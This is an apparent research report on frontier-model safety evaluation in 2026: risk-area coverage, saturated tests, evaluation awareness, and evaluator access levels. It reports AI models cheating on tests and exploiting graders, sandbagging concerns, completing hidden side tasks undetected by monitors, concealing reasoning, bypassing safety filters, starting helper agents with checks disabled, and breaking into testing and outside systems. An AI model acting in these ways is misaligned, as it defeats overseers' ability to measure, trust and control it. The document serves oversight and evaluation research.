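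This result is less bad if METR's staff would also rarely call a new colleague's design useful. They know their field well and have probably already thought of many of the obvious ideas. The test also covered only designs that models produced for people to judge, and a researcher may still save a lot of time by using a model to criticise a draft or write the code. Even so, if the models had been close to replacing the people who invent evaluations, at least one of their designs should have been useful.

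Grading is another obstacle. In the same update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR is adding more tasks that require judgement because models do so well on tasks that software can check. Automated graders are least reliable on these judgement tasks, so people may have to do more of the grading as the tests get harder.

Automated checking also works less well when the model being checked is stronger than the checker. METR gave AI agents a second task besides their assigned one and had another model monitor them for signs of it. How often the monitor caught them depended on the relative strength of the two models. An outside evaluator may have to check an unreleased model with a weaker public one. The evaluator could instead use the unreleased model to check its own work, but a model that cheats on tests might also hide the cheating.

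Human baselines are the hardest part of testing to hand over to AI. They record how long a person needs to complete a task, so letting AI do half the work would change the time being measured. A model could estimate the times instead, but someone would still have to time people on some of the longest tasks to check its estimates.

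## What the tests cover and what they can still show

More people and computing power let evaluators run more tests, but those tests may still miss a danger or be too easy to be informative about it. A coverage count can reveal both problems. It starts from the developer's safety framework, the policy that names the dangers the company will watch for. For each danger, the reader records whether anyone tested for it, whether outsiders did, and whether the model could still score higher on at least one test.

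### A coverage count for three Claude models

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the model in six risk areas from its two safety frameworks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One is that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other is that its expertise could replace one of the few specialists able to design new ones. The other four areas are misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, automated AI research, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

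In this count, outside involvement means taking part in a test or grading it, not just writing a test that Anthropic then ran. A test has room if the model scored below the level that Anthropic itself treats as a warning.

| Risk area | Outsiders involved | Most informative result | Room left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Expert panels | Evading DNA-order screening: met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | Only on this test, which Anthropic plans to drop |
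| New weapons | Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics | Biology experts' median rating: 2 out of 4 | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | None listed | Hidden side tasks: 14–22% completed unnoticed | No warning level given |
| Automated AI research | METR | CoBench, a test on real engineering problems: below the 85% warning level | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | On safeguards only | ExploitBench: 11.8 of 16 steps on average | No warning level given |
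| Manipulation | None listed | Simulated influence campaign: within the warning range | No |

Anthropic tested all six areas, outsiders helped test the model's abilities in three, and two had a test with clear room. The count of two depends heavily on how "room" is defined. If it meant any score short of the maximum, five areas would qualify, because Mythos 5.1 fell short of full marks even on the virology tests it did well on. But room for a higher score is not reassuring when the model has already passed the warning level.

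The next table compares Mythos 5.1 with the models before and after it in the same line, using September's six areas throughout. The June and November figures are minimums because they count only what the September card, evaluators' summaries and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe.

| | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | 6 | 6 | 6 |
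| Tested by anyone | at least 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Tested by outsiders | at least 2 | 3 | at least 2 |
| Test with room left | at least 2 | 2 | at least 1 |

The clearest change is in tests for misalignment. The September card's table of contents lists no outside evaluator for misalignment, while the November card has a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR tested for automated AI research all three times. The figures show that a developer can test every area it names and still have only a few areas where a test can measure further gains in capability. They don't show coverage shrinking.

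A missing result in such a count isn't always a failure. Anthropic sometimes leaves out its most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when a model doesn't advance the frontier and the result is unlikely to change the risk assessment. This seems reasonable as long as readers can see which earlier model's results are being used instead.

### Pages and benchmarks

Counting pages would be an easier way to measure coverage, but it can mislead. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review that skipped parts of the card because they had changed little since the cards for three earlier models. The September card's table of contents ends at page 210. The page count therefore fell by about a third in three months, but the number of risk areas tested does not appear to have fallen.

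Much of a card's length also has little to do with catastrophic risk. In September, Anthropic's chapters on weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks took up 45 pages, while its chapters on general capabilities and the model's welfare took up 40 and 27. The manipulation test, the only evidence listed for one of the six risk areas, took up about two pages.

Counting benchmarks is not much better, because many of them measure nearly the same thing. For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. If the errors in n benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, then for estimating a model's overall ability they are worth only

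n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and 212 are worth about 2.0. The other 202 add almost nothing.

Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on two of METR's own tasks. In one, called Sunlight, a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. In the other, it assesses conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier models at a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its own progress, but METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. Together with an Anthropic researcher's impressions, the two weak results suggested that the model still lacked the judgement that AI research requires.

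### How a test saturates

A saturated test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, but a safety test can stop being useful well before it saturates, because of how it relates to the danger it tests for.

Most of these tests measure an ability that a dangerous model would need but that isn't enough to make a model dangerous. Anthropic describes its test of designing RNA sequences this way. A model that can't design a sequence with a useful function probably can't design a new pathogen, but one that can might still fail at the many other steps. These tests can therefore rule out the danger when a model scores low, but they can't show that a high-scoring model is dangerous.

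At first, a high score is a warning, because few harmless models pass the test. As models improve generally, more of the harmless ones pass too. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with it would pass 95% of the time. The table shows how they should revise their 20% estimate after seeing the result.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
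|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, either result changes the testers' estimate a great deal. In the second row, the model will pass 91% of the time, and a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. The testers then learn almost nothing, though the test costs as much to run as before.

The developer can then find a harder test, rely on experts' judgement, or assume that the model has the ability and add safeguards. Anthropic did all three in 2026.

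### Biology

Anthropic assumed the danger was present for known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 is considered notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and 0.55 on the same test. All three models scored far above the experts, which is not reassuring, and their scores were too close to show much about which model was strongest.

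The model scored low only on the DNA-screening test, and Anthropic doubts that this score is very informative. The test's automatic grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. Anthropic intends to stop using the test. It concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold and kept the safeguards it already had for earlier models.

The automated tests for new weapons were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the RNA task to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 90th percentile at predicting how well sequences would work, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score. Anthropic had already begun reporting two additional measures for this task because they separated recent models more clearly. The model also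 passed the warning level on a second Dyno task, predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly.

The decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons therefore relied on expert judgment. No internal or outside expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it, and sometimes misstated the findings of published papers.

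A less comfortable result came from an exercise by the Frontier Design Group, in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This matters because the threshold for new weapons is about replacing scarce expertise. But the exercise had only five teams and one defensive task, so it can't show that the same would happen with a weapon.

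Another reason to treat the experts' low ratings with caution is that most participants used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but said the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

Mythos 5.2 continued the gradual rise. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have crossed it. Without that figure, readers can't tell how close a low score is to changing the decision.

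### AI research and cyberattacks

Anthropic abandoned its automated AI research tests and did not run them on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already lowered its confidence that automated research posed little risk, partly because these tests had saturated.

The experience of Anthropic's own staff became the most important evidence. They used the model every day and thought it was not close to replacing them. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. This evidence comes from real work, but outsiders can't reproduce it, and METR suspects that staff overestimated how much an earlier model helped them.

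CoBench is a partial replacement. The model is given the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment at Anthropic and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. However, it also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations. A test with this kind of error can still rule out that a model could replace researchers when its score is far below 85%, but the result will be harder to trust when the score is close to 85%.

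In June, METR's software tasks were also too easy to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. By September, METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check. METR still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was uncertain about this.

Models are further from the maximum score on cyber tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Mythos 5.1 completed 11.8 steps on average in a single uninterrupted attempt. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, ExploitBench gives partial credit, so it can distinguish a model that crashes the program from one that nearly takes it over.

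A perfect score on ExploitBench would not show whether a model belongs in Anthropic's higher cyber tier. That tier requires a model to carry out whole operations alone and develop new kinds of attack, while ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. Anthropic said it had not yet seen new offensive methods. It placed the model in the lower tier, described it as "getting closer" to the higher one, and blocked more uses as a precaution.

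The test evidence was weakest for manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training scored within the range linked to Anthropic's higher tier for this risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test. This ranks the two models but doesn't establish whether either could manipulate real people.

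### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that is hard enough can give less evidence about a stronger model. The table of fails and passes above applies to a model that tries its best. Suppose instead that a dangerous model can recognise the test and deliberately fails often enough to pass only 50% of the time instead of 95%. With the same questions and the same harmless models, a fail on the harder test then leaves a 12% chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 1.4% before.

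Sandbagging is when a model deliberately fails a capability test. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of it in Mythos 5.1. In tests of behaviour, the corresponding worry is that a model acts well because it knows it is being tested.

Anthropic measures this by looking inside the model. An AI investigator reads signs of the model's internal state during each test conversation, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped something the model chose to do. The shares come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

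| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures cover cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. They aren't comparable with AISI's earlier results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which measured how often models mentioned a test or identified one when asked.

But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how, or how much, the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. It may have made the model behave better, worse or just differently. The card's wording also left cheema unsure how common the awareness was. Tests could still be a reliable guide to a model that recognised every one of them, if it behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic's written guidance for Claude encourages this.

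A small experiment suggests that recent models differ in this respect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Some runs included an extra line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
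| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. That gap may overstate how much more honest Fable 5.2 is, because it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The results come from a few days' work on one main example, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, honeypots now measure honesty less accurately because the newer model is better at recognizing them.

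Recognising a test can also raise a capability score. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way overstates the model's ability to search, though an evaluator who reads the record will find alarming evidence of its other abilities.

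### Cheating and hidden reasoning

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules in some of its cyber tests, but how often they did so showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the way developers train their models matters a good deal.

It is difficult to catch a model misbehaving during a test. In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alarm. It did no damage, but AISI says it could have got in if the systems had been less secure.

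AISI then tried two simple ways of detecting cheating. The first was to ask the model. Models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. The second was to read the model's visible reasoning, which often did not mention the cheating. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in question, because the length of its reasoning is left to the model. In other cases the reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

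AISI uses both an automated monitor and people who read the records to look for cheating. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but checking takes time and the monitor can miss cases. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, more capable models may hide it better, and each result will need more checking before anyone can rely on it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

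Anthropic's tests of hidden side tasks give more mixed results, because monitors improve too. When Anthropic tried hard to bring out the ability, Mythos Preview completed 15% of the tasks undetected by the company's monitor. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with a stronger monitor, and that model succeeded 22% of the time without visible reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. The stronger monitor roughly kept pace with the newer model only when the model's reasoning was visible.

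### How much better tests can restore

Harder tests are the most direct remedy for saturation. Dyno's RNA sequences and viral shells are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and ExploitBench changes the layout of memory between checks so that a model can't pass by copying a leaked address. These features make a high score more believable, but they don't keep the tests hard for long, since Mythos 5.1 had already passed the warning levels on both of Dyno's tasks. Harder tests are also expensive, as METR's search for longer tasks shows, and they don't make it more difficult for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

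Automation can supply more tests, within limits. CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's engineers have actually solved, so the company can keep adding new ones, and the set was slightly larger in September than in August. The problems are also realistic, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. But this method works only for tasks that people have already done and recorded, and no company has a record of solved problems in designing new weapons. METR's staff also found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them.

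More tests of the same kind do little about evaluation awareness. If an audit of 1,000 conversations finds no misbehaviour and all of them count, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. If the auditor discards the 43% in which awareness shaped the model's choices, 570 remain and the limit rises to about 0.53%. Running 1,750 conversations would bring it back to 0.3%, which is probably feasible for an automated audit.

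The discarded conversations aren't a random sample, because a scene in which the model could seize control of a power station is probably less believable than one in which it could skip a unit test. The auditor could end up with plenty of good evidence about small temptations and almost none about large ones.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three other remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The last could fill the gap that cheema identified. If a developer suppresses the awareness and the model behaves worse, the difference indicates how much bad behavior the awareness was hiding. This is only a rough estimate because suppression might also damage the model in other ways.

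Checks of a model's internals are the most promising for detecting silent awareness, since *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Claude Mythos acted on its awareness of a test and left no trace of that awareness in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. So far, researchers have mostly used internal checks to measure how often the problem occurs, and have not corrected test results for it. Outside evaluators need access to the model's internals to run these checks.

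An addition like peralice's single line needs no such access. An evaluator can run each test with and without the line and report the difference, which takes about twice as many runs. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is weaker evidence because a model that already knew it was being tested would have learned nothing from the line.

Developers can also collect evidence from real work, when a model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring caught the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and starting helper agents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. The rate includes only what the monitor noticed, and Anthropic could measure it only after its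 staff had started using the model.

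## Depth of access to models and information

Access depth is how much of a model an evaluator can see and change, and it limits which tests the evaluator can run. For example, checking a model for silent evaluation awareness requires examining its internals, which most outside evaluators have not been able to do. More time or staff would not remove this limit, so a measure of testing effort needs to record access depth separately.

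### What an evaluator can do at each level

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change everything inside the model. Each kind of access helps the evaluator avoid a different mistake.

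| Access | What the evaluator can do | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: version without refusals | See what the model knows when it doesn't decline | Taking a refusal for inability |
| Black-box: raw reasoning | Read how the model reached its answer | Taking cheating for skill, or a deliberate failure for a real one |
| Grey-box: log-probabilities | Read the odds the model gives each possible next token | Concluding that a rare answer never occurs |
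| Grey-box: fine-tuning | Train the model on examples of the task | Taking a poor attempt for the model's best |
| White-box: internal activations | Read and alter the model's internal states | Taking good behaviour in a test for good behaviour everywhere |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a capability estimate. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted the same runs as successes. An evaluator with only the final scores could not have told honest successes from cheating. Reasoning text helps, though the weakening that AISI reported makes it less reliable.

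Evaluators who can see a model's log-probabilities need far less sampling. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This covers only one exact wording, so the evaluator still has to guess how the model might phrase the answer.

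Fine-tuning gives a better upper limit on a model's ability than prompting does, because training on a few examples of good answers can bring out a skill that prompting misses. With too many examples, the evaluator risks teaching the model something it didn't know.

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. Evaluators can train simple detectors on them, for instance to pick up signs that the model represents a statement as a lie. Charnock and colleagues classify a partial view of activations as grey-box access, and full access, including the ability to change them, as white-box. They cite work in which white-box attacks uncovered dangerous abilities that input-output testing had missed.

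### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, how the developer deploys the model, internal test results, and safety measures. Minimal disclosure of internal test results, for example, includes only the developer's claims about what it found. Substantial disclosure adds methods and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure provides full reports and transcripts.

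They then combine the parts into three access levels and suggest when each might be suitable.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, reasoning and versions without refusals | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
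| AL3 | Adds full internals and full access to the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability |

The paper ties access levels to capability only loosely. It gives no figure for a "significant jump" or a "step-change", and its main text suggests AL3 for "significant jumps", the same size of jump as for AL2. It also suggests AL3 where a release decision depends on the results, or where privacy tools make white-box access safe. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about which level a new model needs.

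AL1 is more demanding than "minimal" suggests. It includes performance figures for the safety filters, a description of how they work, and the EU code's 20 business days. None of the evaluations since 2024 with a published window received that much time. On a strict reading, all of them fall below the lowest level, whether the evaluator had three days with the model's outputs or 15 days with a version stripped of its biological safeguards. The authors say that companies need not provide the same level on every part, so it makes more sense to score the parts separately.

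### Scoring depth without averaging it

For model access, a scale from 0 to 4 is enough:

| Score | Deepest access before release |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The outputs of one or more versions |
| 2 | The model's reasoning, or a version without refusals or filters |
| 3 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities or a limited view of internals |
| 4 | Full view and control of internals |

Scores 1 and 2 both fall within the black-box level. Splitting it is useful because most of the recent change has happened there.

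These numbers only rank the levels of access, so combining them with days can mislead. A simple average treats one extra day as equal to the step from black-box to grey-box access. Multiplying is no better, because the result can depend on how the levels are numbered. If one evaluator has 20 days at score 1 and another has 6 days at score 3, the products are 20 and 18, and the first appears to have had slightly more access. If the scale is renumbered as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps the order, the products become 20 and 24, and the second evaluator is ahead.

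No choice of numbers would fix this, because the value of an extra day depends on what the evaluator is looking for. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. At a million random queries a day, an evaluator would cover one in 500 million of them in 20 days and one in 250 million in 40. A clever tester would do better than random guessing, but Charnock and colleagues still consider some vulnerabilities, including backdoors, very hard to detect with black-box access, even for someone who has the full training dataset. Extra days are a better substitute for deeper access when the evaluator is looking for the answer that appears once in 10,000 tries, since enough queries will eventually produce it.

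Deep access can't replace time. An evaluator who has full access to a model's internals for one day, but no tools ready for that model, might spend the day getting tools to run. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is worth less in a short evaluation because evaluators don't have time to read it.

It is safer to report depth and days side by side, and to call one evaluation stronger only if it is at least as good on both. This leaves some pairs unranked. For example, METR had 10 to 15 weekdays with o3 at a documented depth score of 1, and 10 weekdays with Claude Mythos 5.1 at a depth score of 2. Which access was better depends on the question METR wanted to answer.

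### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The scores below are minimums, based on the deepest access that public documents establish. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that o3's outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The later rows draw on the evaluators' accounts and on Charnock and colleagues. ND means "not disclosed".

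| Release | Evaluator | Model access | Score | Non-public information | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside testers | Early checkpoints | 1 | ND | ND |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Early checkpoints, launch candidates | 1 | ND | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Raw reasoning | 2 | OpenAI's word that its own results did not conflict with METR's | 15–17 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | API | 1 | A small amount about capabilities | ND |
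| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Raw reasoning, "railfree" version | 2 | Questionnaire answers, internal incidents | ND |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | API with visible reasoning | 2 | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, staff interview | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | 0 | ND | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | Version without biological safeguards | 2 | ND | 15 |

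Depth of access has risen by only about one step, while testing windows have stayed short. The score for METR's documented access to OpenAI's models rose from 1 to 2 in 2025 and was still 2 in June 2026. Better reporting could explain part of the rise. METR didn't say in June whether it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, so the score of 1 for that model may be too low. One evaluator's depth of access can also fall to nothing while another's increases, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

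The growth in non-public information is more striking. METR received one assurance about GPT-5, and a year later it had hundreds of benchmark scores and an interview. But METR relied mainly on this material, and much of it was Anthropic's account of its own model. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure this kind of dependence, with auditors at the lower levels relying heavily on what the company tells them. The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An evaluator can therefore receive far more information and still be almost as easy for a dishonest developer to mislead.

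No evaluation in the table has a documented score above 2, although grey-box access is not new. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI documents from 2023 on fine-tuning with custom data and viewing log-probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses. That access would score 3, but it was to the safeguards rather than the model. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

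More recent arrangements extend the length of model access more than its depth. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December 2026. The nonprofit's staff will be able to read raw reasoning, use at least one model that OpenAI keeps internal, and review some of its unpublished alignment tests. This access scores 2 and lasts about 30 weekdays, including holidays. OpenAI has not tied it to a launch, so it isn't a pre-release window.

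### What deeper access costs

Companies have good reasons to limit how much access evaluators get. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. With activations and gradients (which show how a change inside the model would alter its output), it might recover some of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole all the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would be useful to a criminal. An evaluator that works for several developers could also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

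Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between diffuse and concentrated secrets. Diffuse secrets, such as training data or a model's reasoning, are valuable only in bulk, so the developer can protect them by keeping them on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. If a competitor needed a billion tokens of reasoning to copy a model's skills, and the evaluator could export 10 megabytes a day (2.5 million tokens at four bytes each), the theft would take 400 days. A concentrated secret, such as an improvement to the training algorithm, fits in a few sentences, so no export limit can contain it once the evaluator has read it. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

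The simplest way to protect the weights is an interface through which evaluators run grey-box and some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also suggests secure rooms, and software that lets evaluators run programs on a model's internals without copying them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts and logs of every file an evaluator opens, both routine in other industries. They are more cautious about cryptographic tools, which probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

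Access to training data needs to expand more gradually. Apollo proposes starting with data from an old training run, which is less sensitive, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Alternatively, the evaluator could send the developer instructions for an automated grader and receive only the scores. This protects the data well, but an evaluator who never sees the raw text will struggle to notice when the grader is wrong.

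Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have information to keep private, namely their test questions. If an evaluator runs its tests on the developer's machines, the developer might see the questions, and later models could be trained on them. Testing on the developer's premises therefore reduces the developer's risk but increases the evaluator's.

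Deeper access also requires better security at the evaluator. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, well outside their task. Although nobody had leaked anything, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work, having lost weeks.

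The developer's staff have to set up these protections and supervise their use, and those who know how are often busy. A single liaison and standard terms would shorten negotiations. Apollo's proposal for assessing training runs avoids delaying the release, because outsiders can examine checkpoints, data and records of the developer's interventions while training continues. It also guards against being misled by a scheming model that learned to hide during training, before outsiders examined it, a possibility that no test of the final model can rule out.

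Deeper access may also limit what the public learns, because developers want more control over reports that draw on their secrets. METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI didn't use this right to change any conclusion. METR supported the arrangement as a prototype but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

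### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that black-box tests can no longer support strong claims about loss of control, because models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Its best evidence comes from joint work with OpenAI on o3. When researchers deleted the parts of o3's reasoning where it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have reported only the 13.2% rate.

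Editing a model's written reasoning does not remove awareness of being tested that the model never writes down. Apollo cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which detectors applied to the model's internal states found this unstated awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

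Apollo makes three demands:

- Evaluators should receive, at minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and internal activations.
- A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests should let outsiders do the same.
- Outsiders should get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

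Much of the first demand is for what Charnock and colleagues call black-box or grey-box access, so it is more modest than the title suggests. The demand for parity is probably the most useful for keeping pace, because outsiders' access would deepen whenever developers invented better methods, while a fixed list of tools goes out of date. However, a developer that never looked inside its models would not have to let outsiders do so either.

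Apollo goes too far in asking evaluators to assume that a model's awareness of being tested always materially affects a black-box result. In peralice's small experiment, telling Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark barely changed how often it cheated. Apollo would also benefit from the access it recommends. But the figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that the effect can be large, and an evaluator can't tell in advance whether it will be large for a given model.

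OpenAI defended a review of its methods instead of independent tests by arguing that large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. This is a reasonable argument against having outsiders do enormous fine-tuning runs, but a weaker reason to deny outside testers access to activations or to a switch that OpenAI's own testers already use.

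*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI offered four outside organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is less access than OpenAI's own researchers have, because outside evaluators have to show that they need it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when critics complained about the narrow terms, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

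One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which no evaluator in the table above is known to have done. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

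## Assessors working inside the companies

An access window covers only the last days or weeks before a release. By then the developer has been training the model for months, and its staff may already use it to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. If the developer uses the model only internally, there is no pre-release window to count. A measure of testing effort that counts only these windows leaves out some of the periods when a model is most dangerous.

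OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its own models during cybersecurity tests, and that the press reported one at Meta in August.

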